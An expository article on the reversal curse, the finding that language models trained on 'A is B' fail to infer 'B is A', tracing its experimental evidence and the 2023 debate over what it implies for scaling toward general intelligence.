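# The reversal curse and other simple generalization failures cited against scaling

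## Background: how language models learn facts, and an older argument about generalization

The reversal curse is a failure of generalization in which a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" becomes no more likely to produce A when given B. Researchers reported it in September 2023, and in 2024 another group found that leading models failed a short question about how many sisters a girl's brother has. Critics cited both results against scaling, the strategy of improving models by increasing their parameters, training data and computation. They argued that if such large systems still miss steps this simple, making them larger will not produce general intelligence. Evaluating this argument requires some knowledge of how language models learn facts and of a dispute about neural networks that began in the 1980s.

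### Training on the next token

An autoregressive language model takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to about 1.5 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

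Training starts from random weights. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The network receives "Canberra is the capital of" and gives "Australia" some probability, at first a tiny one. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have raised that probability, and the training software shifts all the weights accordingly. It does this at every position in billions of tokens of text. The quantity that training drives down is the loss,

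L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that really came next, averaged over all T tokens. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6.

During training, the network only predicts each token from the tokens before it. The sentence about Canberra therefore never directly trains it to produce "Canberra" after "Australia". That would take another sentence that mentions Australia before Canberra.

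### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and whatever the model retains about Canberra is stored in them. It has no list of sentences to search. But a model can also use a fact stated in its context, the text it is processing. Owain Evans, who led the 2023 study of the reversal curse, gave the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus an example with the actor Tom Cruise. Models that had memorized in training that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer failed when asked whose parent Pfeiffer is, but succeeded when the prompt stated the fact. When both names are in the context, the model only has to pick out the right one. Otherwise it has to retrieve Cruise's name from the weights, starting from Pfeiffer's, which the training text usually put last.

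A base model is a network that has had only next-token training on a large general collection of text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of texts. Experimenters like it because they can insert an invented fact and know exactly in which order the training text gave it. Companies use fine-tuning, along with other methods, to turn base models into assistants, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, describes developers as seeking more and more of their gains in this later stage. This stage also produces reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The steps become part of the context, so a fact that the model retrieves from its weights early in the chain is available to later steps as text.

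### The scaling argument

What Kaplan and colleagues found was a regularity in the loss. For a network with N parameters, and with data and computation plentiful enough not to get in the way,

L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss fell in the same manner with the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and with computation (exponent 0.050). The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest about two million times as many, and the curve showed no sign of bending at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, improved roughly in step.

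The scaling argument adds two steps to this measurement. First, text records what people know and how they reason, so a model should need more of that knowledge and reasoning to predict text better. Second, since the loss falls predictably with size, larger models should gain broad abilities and eventually general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues leaned towards the first step when they remarked that language can express the vast majority of reasoning tasks, but they predicted only that larger models would perform better and learn from fewer examples. Others drew the bolder conclusion about general intelligence, and the industry spent money on it. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The largest standard run in the 2020 paper used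 about 10^21, by that paper's formula. With an exponent of 0.050, this hundred-thousandfold increase would reduce the loss by a little under half.

Marcus objected to the argument in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published before anyone had reported the reversal curse. He wrote that the scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably did. There is little to dispute about the laws' status as observations. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the power law as a local empirical model, with slopes that differ between experimental regimes, and adds a floor below which the loss does not fall.

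His other objection, which matters more here, is that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so a curve that measures one does not measure the other. In that form it is hard to test, but a narrower version is easier to defend. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a kind of question that rarely appears in text adds almost nothing to it. The curve can therefore stay smooth while a model fails every question of that kind, and it would look the same whether or not the reversal curse existed.

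### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple interconnected units that learn by changing their weights. Their case rests on a property they named systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They pointed out that nobody knows their native language the way a person could know a language from memorizing an enormous phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

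Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then the rule that permits "John loves the girl" also permits "the girl loves John." They held that the same must be true of thoughts, and that the mental representations of the two situations contain the same parts in a different arrangement.

In the networks they had in view, a unit or group of units stands for a whole state of affairs and has no such parts. A researcher may label one unit "John loves the girl", but the label has no effect on how the network operates, and finding that unit is no reason to expect another for the girl loving John. Such networks should therefore have gaps everywhere in what they can do. A network might infer that John went to the store from a premise about two people going, or about four, but not about three.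 An animal with a mind of this kind could be, in their phrase, "aRb sighted but bRa blind". It could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the opposite choice. They granted that whether such animals exist is an empirical question, but bet that such animals generally do not.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic, since a designer could give every aRb unit a bRa partner. They objected that nothing in connectionism explains why all minds are systematic, and that the only known mechanism for producing systematicity throughout was a symbol-processing system with structured representations. People often take from this the stronger claim that networks cannot be systematic.

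They had no objection in principle to the idea that networks are the machinery on which a symbol-processing mind runs, as transistors are for a program. They also allowed that networks might account for part of cognition, most plausibly statistical inference. They thought it unpromising to keep representations without structure or to combine structured ones with mere association. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the attack assumed connectionists did without structured representations, when many had already tried to build them into networks.

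The 1988 argument only loosely anticipates the reversal curse. Systematicity concerns which thoughts a mind can have, and "John loves the girl" does not entail "the girl loves John." The reversal curse involves statements that do entail their reverse, and it concerns whether a model can retrieve a stored fact. A model could represent both orders and still fail to retrieve one of them.

### Marcus's copying networks

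A closer forerunner is an experiment on copying. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small networks to return whatever string of binary digits they received, and withheld one kind of string. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he cut the problem down to four digits:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
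| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 | ? |

The training strings all end in 0, so they are even when read as binary numbers, while the test string is odd. People nearly always answer 1111, but the network generally answered 1110.

The rule by which back-propagation changes a weight shows why. For the connection from unit i to output unit j,

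change in weight = learning rate × error signal of j × activation of i,

and the error signal of j depends on the difference between what unit j produced and what it should have produced. In every training example the fourth input digit is 0. Its activation is 0, the product is 0, and the weights leading out of it stay at their random starting values. The fourth output digit, meanwhile, should always be 0, so training pushes the weights that feed it towards settings that give 0 whatever the other digits are. The correct values of the first three output digits appear nowhere in the error signal of the fourth. However well the network copies the first three digits, none of that carries over. When the last input digit is 1 for the first time, the output still ends in 0.

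None of the training examples ended in 1, and the network extended that pattern. Marcus argued that people extend a different pattern, not that the network's answer was illogical.

The 1998 experiment used ten-digit binary strings and a network with three layers of ten units. The network mastered the task when trained on all 1,024 possible strings. When trained only on the even numbers, it answered ten ones with nine ones followed by a 0. The failure remained when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples. He described a new input as inside the "training space" if each of its feature values had occurred in training, even if the combination was new. In the four-digit example, 0110 lies inside and 1111 outside. His networks could often handle new inputs inside this space, depending on their design, but could not extend a one-to-one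 rule such as copying to inputs outside it.

He also tested a direct ancestor of today's language models, the network Jeffrey Elman had used for next-word prediction in 1990. After training it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", Marcus gave it "a blicket is a". It did not predict "blicket". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted no word strongly.

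One objection to this work is that people have had far more experience than the networks, and Marcus's answer to it bears on scaling. He argued that more examples of the same kind would not help, because a network of this design could train on "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Examples of another kind would not necessarily help either. He trained a network to copy all ten-digit binary strings, both even and odd, and then trained it to reverse strings using only the even numbers. It did not extend the new rule to the odd numbers, even though the copying task had given it plenty of training on strings ending in 1.

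One of Marcus's examples closely resembles the reversal curse. A person who hears that the sibling of Cain is Abel immediately infers that the sibling of Abel is Cain. Marcus argued that Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network for family relations could not make this inference about new people, because each new person required a new unit with untrained connections. He derived this from the rule for updating the network's connections. Hinton's tests had not included such a case.

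Marcus's argument covers only networks that spread a variable over several units and adjust each connection from local information. A network that represents a whole number by the activation of one unit, joined to one output unit by a weight of 1, copies every number correctly. Networks with nonlocal learning rules might also succeed, though in *Relations between Variables* he judged it too early to evaluate the first attempts at such rules. He doubted that any successful network would be a real alternative to symbols. If a network could apply a rule to any item, he expected it to contain variables and operations on them in some physical form. This wider thesis is hard to refute, because a defender can redescribe a successful network as a symbol system.

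Language models are still trained by back-propagation, but most are now transformers, which can copy a word from earlier in the context to the output even when the word is new. The blicket test is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, since the word to be copied is in the prompt. A model can't copy a fact this way if the fact is stored only in its weights. In 2023, Marcus linked a failure with such facts to earlier arguments in his own book and by Fodor and Pylyshyn.

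## September 2023: models trained on "A is B" fail at "B is A"

Marcus was referring to the reversal curse. A group managed by Evans came across it while studying what language models can work out from facts in their training text when the prompt does not repeat those facts. Two members of the group, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, noticed that the models could not reverse a fact from "A is B" to "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) then tested this directly in *The Reversal Curse*. They posted the first version on September 21, 2023, and the machine learning conference ICLR published the final version the following year.

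"The Reversal Curse" applies the term only when A never follows B in the training texts. Even "A is B. A is also C" falls outside the definition, because the second A comes after B.

### Ninety invented facts

For the first experiment, the researchers made up 90 facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", so that none could have appeared in the earlier training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model under test. They divided the facts into three groups of 30. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group gave every fact in both orders, which the researchers hoped would teach the model that facts can be reversed and lead it to apply this to the other two groups. GPT-4 filled in sentence templates to produce 30 rewordings of each fact in each order required, for a total of 3,600 training texts. After fine-tuning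 GPT-3 on these, the researchers tested it on the first two groups, with ten new rewordings per fact.

The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Forward questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

GPT-3 had clearly learned the facts, since it nearly always gave the right name when shown a description from the second group in wording it had not seen. The 50.0% is lower probably because answers had to match exactly and descriptions are longer than names. On reversed questions about the first group, GPT-3 scored below the 3.3% expected from picking at random among the group's 30 names.

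An accuracy of zero can still hide partial learning. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would go on answering wrongly. Berglund and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities themselves. For each name-first fact they gave the model ten prompts containing the description, took the logarithm of the probability of the correct name and averaged the ten values. They did the same for a wrong name chosen at random. They fine-tuned each of four sizes of GPT-3 three times, which made twelve comparisons. Four of them came out as follows:

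| Parameters | Correct name (mean log-probability) | Random name (mean log-probability) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69 | −10.54 | 0.77 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.20 | −9.26 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.81 |
| 175 billion | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.62 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect on which name is more likely. None of the twelve p-values fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a second statistical test found no significant difference either. The logarithms in the third row correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 for the correct name and 1 in 29,000 for the random one. With only 30 names in each run, the test could have missed a small increase in the correct name's probability, possibly even a doubling. But in eleven of the twelve runs the correct name was on average slightly less likely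 than the random one, so there is no sign of a weak effect that a larger sample would reveal.

The results stayed flat as model size increased 500-fold, from 350 million parameters to 175 billion. This finding matters most for the argument about scaling, but it covers only model size, because the researchers kept the fine-tuning texts the same. In practice, developers also add training data, and more text means more facts that appear in both orders. The experiment excluded such facts by design.

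To help the models, Berglund and colleagues tried twenty combinations of learning rate and number of texts per training update. They also repeated the experiment on Llama-1, a family of models from Meta, and built a larger set of 40,000 texts, with 100 facts per group and 100 rewordings of each. After training on this set, the smallest GPT-3 answered 99.9% of forward questions correctly for description-first facts and 9.8% for name-first facts. On reversed questions, it scored 0.0% for both.

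Another attempt used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a short series of artificial inputs placed before the text. The researchers tuned a Llama-1 model this way on 30 rewordings of a single fact about an invented film director, Daphne Barrington. Afterwards, the model gave her name about the same probability after someone else's description as after her own. None of the changes produced generalization to the reversed order. The researchers acknowledged that such a negative result is hard to prove, since an untried setup might succeed.

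"The Reversal Curse" reports one clear exception. Every size of GPT-3 could reverse a statement when the prompt contained it along with three worked examples of the task. All scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them. Since a model with 350 million parameters could reverse a statement in its prompt, the failure of a model 500 times as large to reverse one stored in its weights does not come from misunderstanding what "is" means in such a sentence.

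### Identity, deduction and meta-learning

"A is B" implies "B is A" only if "is" expresses identity, as in a = b. "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a class, and "the apple is red" gives the apple a property, so neither sentence can be reversed. Readers raised this point within days. In the comments on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Dennis Paul Himes observed that the grammatical article is a good clue, since "the composer of" signals identity while "a man" signals membership. By that rule, the invented facts about composers and directors are identities, and their reversals follow.

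The first abstract used the example of Olaf Scholz, "the ninth Chancellor of Germany". J. W. Brewer pointed out in the same comments that Scholz is the ninth only if the count starts with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it starts in 1871, the ninth is Friedrich Ebert. The final abstract instead uses Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space.

In *LLMs trained on A is B fail to learn B is A*, the forum post that announced the paper, Berglund and colleagues called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction", as they did in the first abstract. But they added that training teaches a model to predict what people write, which is not always what is true, so a model might have inferred that B is A and still not produce the sentence when prompted. No experiment on the model's outputs could directly rule that out.

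The researchers put more weight on what they called a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model had not learned from its data how to generalize. People often vary the order in which they mention things. A collection of text that contains "A is B" is therefore more likely than other collections to contain "B is A" as well:

P("B is A" appears | "A is B" appears) > P("B is A" appears).

A model that had learned this regularity would raise its probability for "B is A" after training on "A is B", even without any grasp of logic. The comparison of correct and random names measures this effect, and it showed no increase. The meta-learning claim is therefore the better supported of the two, and the final abstract kept it but dropped the phrase about deduction.

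This version of the claim also holds up against some of the doubts about "is". In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers argued that a model would benefit from an association from B to A even when the relation cannot be reversed. If A is the mother of B, then B is not the mother of A, but a sentence such as "B knows A" becomes more plausible. Such an association should have made the correct name at least somewhat more likely than a random one.

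### Celebrities and their parents

In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues used real facts instead of invented ones to test whether the curse affects what a deployed model knows about the world. They took a list of 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name each one's mother and father. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, and it answered correctly for 33% of the pairs. The example of Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, comes from this experiment.

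The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction. A model with no directional weakness should therefore have scored close to 100% on the reversed questions, not 79%. It would have fallen a little short, since a few of the first answers were presumably lucky, but luck can hardly account for the two thirds that GPT-4 failed to reverse.

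The scoring of the reversed question was also lenient. A parent may have several children, so GPT-4 might reasonably name a sibling of the celebrity. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the researchers could not check how often each fact appeared in each order. They conjectured that text about celebrities rarely names the parent first, which would make the gap an example of the reversal curse.

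Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, as the parents of celebrities often are. The prompt also let the model reply "I don't know" when it had no answer, and one of its three worked examples was such a reply. To address this, Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 models that had not had such training, and these too recalled parents much better than children. Refusals may still have lowered GPT-4's figure.

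Tom Cruise was a poor example because his mother goes by more than one name. One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that they had not known this and should have highlighted someone else. A comment titled *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* describes a better test, which uses lesser-known celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', so that the parent's name does not reveal part of the answer. The tester first checks that the model can name the parent, then asks for the child in a separate conversation so that the child's name is not already in the context.

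A reader of the announcement got around the problem by having GPT-4 produce the name itself. The reader told it that, if it did not know who Pfeiffer's son was, it should list famous people with their mothers and look for the answer in the list. GPT-4 then usually answered Tom Cruise. Each item in such a list goes from child to parent, the direction in which the model can retrieve the fact.

### Instructions in two orders

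In the third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. Some models got instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others got "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The two forms mean the same thing and differ only in order. In the test, each model received only the question and had to give the prescribed answer.

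The models came from the Llama-1 family and had 7, 13 or 30 billion parameters. They gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time after training on instructions that put the question first, but less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer first. That low rate held in five runs at each size and did not improve over twenty passes through the data. Even 7% probably overstates what the models had learned, because the prescribed answers fitted their questions in meaning, so a model could sometimes be right by picking a familiar answer that seemed to fit.

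This experiment attracted much less attention than the one with celebrities, but it rules out the objection that the effect depends on how a reader interprets "is", because neither form of the instruction states an identity. The order of the two parts was enough to produce the effect.

### Tracing the influence of training texts

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had come across the same asymmetry a month earlier. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, wanted to know which training texts contribute most to a given output. The direct way to find out is to add a text to the training data, train again and compare, which is far too expensive to do for every text. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. For a training text z and an output q, the estimate is proportional to

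∇log p(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

The first factor is the direction of weight change that would make q more probable, and the last is the direction in which training on z would push the weights. The matrix G measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in the weights, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when training on z would also make q more probable.

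Grosse and colleagues computed such scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One output they examined was "George Washington" as the continuation of "The first President of the United States was". In the most influential training texts, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name.

To test this pattern, they wrote sentences about made-up things and calculated how much training on each sentence would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence, even when heavily reworded, while those that gave the name first had much less.

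The remaining influence had nothing to do with the fact. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency from a sentence in the wrong order, its influence score stayed the same. Seeing the string "Zorald Pfaff" had made that string a little more likely in general but had given the model no information about who was president of Astrobia. A second test, with an invented substance called gleem made of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same result.

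The effect also appeared in translation. For an output that translated English into Mandarin, the most influential texts were mostly English passages followed by their Mandarin versions. Swapping the two halves generally cut the influence at least tenfold. In one example that Grosse and colleagues printed in full, the influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English half added very little in the swapped version.

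Larger models generalized more abstractly in most respects, but they were still sensitive to word order. The texts that influenced an 810-million-parameter model often shared only a few words with the output, while those that influenced the 52-billion-parameter model were related to it in meaning. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warned that they may miss larger reorganizations during training. A model might learn to generalize across word orders through such a reorganization, and influence functions would not detect it.

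### Models trained from scratch

None of the three sets of experiments so far controlled the order in which facts appeared in a model's original training. Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model that has already learned an enormous number of others, and it may not reflect how a model acquires most of its knowledge. One commenter on the announcement predicted that order would matter less for strong models, and perhaps not at all, if the invented facts were part of the original training. The GPT-4 results on celebrities concerned original training, but nobody outside OpenAI knew what that training contained.

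Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training. Their paper became public on September 25, 2023, four days after the first version of *The Reversal Curse*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the city where that employer is based. Before the questions, the models trained only on six-sentence biographies that stated these facts and always started with the person's name.

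For half the people, the training data also included reversed questions with their answers, such as asking who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. For the other half, the models saw only the biographies and were then tested on reversed questions. The models thus had tens of thousands of answered reversed questions to learn from. Berglund and colleagues had tried the same approach with 30 facts.

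Accuracy on reverse questions stayed near zero even on the easiest task, which gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It stayed there when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order and the full name at the start of every sentence. On forward questions, average accuracy rose from 9.7% with one biography per person to over 96.6% with five reworded and shuffled ones. The models had stored the facts but could retrieve them only when given the name.

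The researchers then moved the name so that it first appeared in the second sentence in one version of the data, in the third in another, and at the very end in two more. Accuracy improved only in these versions, where some of the attributes came before the name. The questions were then forward questions, at least for those attributes, so the improvement is not an exception to the curse.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", whatever their size. The claim about size goes further than their evidence. Their basic model was a twelve-layer network, and the largest was 5.5 times its size, trained on up to fifty times as many biographies but still far smaller than GPT-3. Extending their conclusion to larger models depends on the other experiments. The three kinds of evidence are more convincing together than any one is alone: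 fine-tuning large models on known facts, estimating influence in large models with their original training data, and fully controlling the training of small models.

Their study also found order effects that do not involve reversing a statement. In one set of biographies, the employer's name always came before the employer's city. Models trained on it could give both, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to give the city first. In other cases, a model could recite a person's full birth date but not give the year alone, apparently because it had to produce the month and day first.

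The models also performed poorly when a question required one step beyond a stored fact. A model that had learned everyone's birth month needed 10,000 training examples to classify the month as even or odd with 75% accuracy, even though there are only twelve months. With the same number of examples, it reached 94% when it wrote out the month before answering. Reversal is therefore one of several operations that these models performed badly on facts stored in their weights.

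Allen-Zhu and Li also tested reversed retrieval on GPT-4 as an illustration. Given a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. This is a weak comparison with people, because few readers could recite a novel backwards, and a sentence does not entail the one before it. Berglund and colleagues noted that people also find sequences such as the alphabet harder to recall in reverse, though they knew of no human effect as stark as the one in their first experiment. For a fairer task, Allen-Zhu and Li chose Chinese idioms and lines of poetry, which they expected many high school graduates in China to recall in both directions. GPT-4 had great difficulty recalling them in reverse.

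GPT-4 did better with the Bible. When asked which verse comes before a given one, it could write the verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with the new number. Bible texts online print numbers both before and after verses, so the model had learned both steps in training, from verse to number and from number to verse.

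## Autumn 2023: the first dispute over what the result meant

Few readers doubted the experiments, but they drew opposite conclusions. In September 2023, Marcus took the result as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was not close. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, some participants replied that this did not follow, and one argued that the failure might not matter at all.

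### Marcus's argument from the training data

Marcus reasoned that the training text of a large model must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relations, many of them close to the ones in the experiments. He asked how anyone could say that AGI is close if a system trained on so many examples still fails at such an elementary relation. This argument about data continues his 1998 claim that more examples of the same kind would not help. He did not mention GPT-3's flat results across model sizes, which would have supported him.

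He called language models "pointillistic masses of blurry memory", meaning that their answers depend on the exact wording of a question and on what is in the training text. He thought the field needed new mechanisms, perhaps neurosymbolic ones, or a different approach altogether. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. A program that stores facts as symbols can apply the rule that a = b implies b = a to every entry, including new ones, without needing examples.

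Language Log also presented the paper as one of the clearest recent arguments for neurosymbolic AI, or at least against the hope that ever-larger language models will solve every problem. The second conclusion has much better support. The experiments found a failure that a 500-fold increase in model size did not fix, but they did not test any hybrid system.

Marcus compared the result to a counterexample in mathematics, such as 9, which refutes the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime even though 3, 5 and 7 fit it. The comparison is fair when applied to the belief that large models automatically draw the obvious consequences of what they have learned, which some people did hold. One LessWrong commenter would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models, on the theory that training compresses a sentence about Cruise's mother into an abstract association that the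 model can express in many ways. One of the paper's authors had asked a number of AI researchers before publication, and many of them were surprised. But the claim that scaling will produce AGI is about systems that did not exist in 2023, so a failure by GPT-4 can make it less likely but can't refute it.

### Patel's Skeptic and Believer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (December 2023) presented the wider question as a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic and a Believer.

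The Skeptic makes a stronger claim than Marcus, that nobody has good evidence that scaling has worked even so far, and he cites the example of Tom Cruise's mother to support it. He dismisses high scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as memorization. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can complete changes to real software on its own, GPT-4 had managed 1.7% of the tasks and Claude 2 4.8%. He sees the same pattern in a model that had trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

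He connects this to a shortage of text. He estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more language data than developers seemed to have. If models generalize this badly from 20,000 years of input, he argues, two billion years' worth may not be enough. In an appendix, he says a child who learns that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model needs to be trained on the same information many times in many contexts. The reversal curse is a small example of what he describes, because learning a new fact does not change how the model answers a closely related question.

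The Believer argues mostly from the trend. Benchmark performance had improved consistently while computation grew a hundred-millionfold, and he sees no reason to expect a hard limit exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. He addresses the reversal curse only in the appendix, where he says that chimpanzees surely have weaknesses "far more damning than the reversal curse", but that their brains had no fundamental limit that tripling the size and some fine-tuning could not fix. In support, he cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who showed that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass.

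The analogy is fair in that an embarrassing weakness in a small system may be absent from a larger one of the same general design. But the flat results for GPT-3 suggested that this particular weakness does not go away with size. The Believer also names no specific failure in chimpanzees, and uses "some fine-tuning" to cover everything evolution changed in the human brain apart from its size. Patel introduced the appendix by saying he did not understand its topics well enough to work out what they implied for scaling.

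Speaking for himself, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and that neither language models nor anything even roughly like them would get there. The two figures add up to 100%, which excludes the possibility of the same approach succeeding after 2040, so they are best read as rough weights. Because the 70% also includes new algorithms, someone could accept it and still agree with Marcus that reversal needs a method nobody had yet found.

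### The replies on LessWrong

Commenting on the announcement by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, a participant whom another commenter called Leo objected to reading too much into the result. He wrote that such limitations do not imply that machine learning cannot lead to AGI, that AGI is far off, or that an AGI would share them. He expected that an AGI told that A is B would probably know that B is A, but he thought this ability could appear abruptly or come from a new algorithm instead of growing gradually along a scaling law.

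This is logically right, but it is compatible with almost any evidence, because a flat curve like GPT-3's could appear whether or not an abrupt change was coming. A new algorithm is also close to what Marcus was asking for. He and Leo could both have been right if all that was missing was a modest change in how developers train neural networks. They disagreed more about how large a change AGI would require than about whether the failure was real.

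Leo suspected that models store the same fact separately for different contexts, and he called this "denormalized", a term from database design. Another participant explained the term with a table of users. If several members of a family live together, a database can store their address once and have each person's record point to it, or it can put a copy in each record. With copies, correcting one record doesn't change the others. If models store facts in a similar way, that would explain why training a model on a fact in one order does nothing for the other order.

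Others also thought the problem was in how models store facts, not in their ability to reason. Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can perform the inference. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, compared the model's memory to a lookup table with a separate entry for each direction. Another commenter spent about ten minutes adjusting a prompt for GPT-3.5 until it could pick Pfeiffer's son from a list of celebrities. Once Cruise's name is in the prompt, the model can start from him and retrieve his mother. This is weak evidence, though, because the commenter knew the answer and kept changing the prompt until it appeared. The model may have picked Cruise for another reason, such as his being the most famous name on the list.

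Evans had already told Marcus that models succeed when the relevant fact is in the prompt. Marcus counted this as part of the problem, writing that a user shouldn't have to ask in a special way to get the answer. So the two sides agreed on what the models could do. The open question was whether a general intelligence has to draw inferences from what it has learned without being shown the relevant fact. Needing a better prompt is a minor inconvenience for someone with a single question about a celebrity, but it is a bigger problem in research, where nobody may know in advance which stored facts belong together.

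Storage does not fully explain the failure either. Models can draw some conclusions from facts in their weights, as one of the authors pointed out in the same discussion. In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, a model answered in German after combining facts from two separate fine-tuning documents. It did so only when the training set contained at least ten rewordings of each fact, and the researchers did not know why the rewordings helped. This result counts against the Skeptic's picture of pure memorization. It also makes the reversal curse more puzzling, since reversing a fact looks easier than combining two.

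### Gwern's argument about the standard

A different objection grants that models fail to reverse facts and asks why anyone should care. The critics' argument has roughly this form:

1. A system that generalizes well infers "B is A" from "A is B".
2. Language models do not make this inference.
3. Therefore, language models do not generalize well.

Someone convinced that the conclusion is false can accept the second line and reject the first. The essayist Gwern collects examples of this move from philosophy, science and politics in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, and applied it to the reversal curse in a comment under the LessWrong announcement. Gwern argued that if comparing an approximate system with an ideal reveals a flaw that causes no important loss in practice, the flaw "may simply disprove the value of that idealized standard". Both the essay and the comment quote Wittgenstein's remark that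 a contradiction in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic containing one could be very useful.

Gwern argued that the flaw matters little in practice. A question and answer that come up at least occasionally in the real world will also appear in the training text, where a model can memorize them, and failing questions that never come up can't affect performance. Hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, so the model does not learn the answer. Gwern also doubted that reversal is as simple as it looks. A model has to learn to reverse only the relations where reversal holds, so storing facts in one direction might be an advantage.

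The dilemma holds only if the importance of a fact matches how often people write about it. One of the authors replied that this fails for new research, because a recent or underrated discovery may be very important and still appear in few texts, perhaps in only one order. The same author gave the example of a coin whose many flips are recorded in different wordings across the training documents. No single text contains the conclusion that the coin is biased, so a model would have to combine the results to work it out. This is a good answer to the dilemma, and it shifts the dispute from everyday questions to scientific work, where Marcus's worry is more serious.

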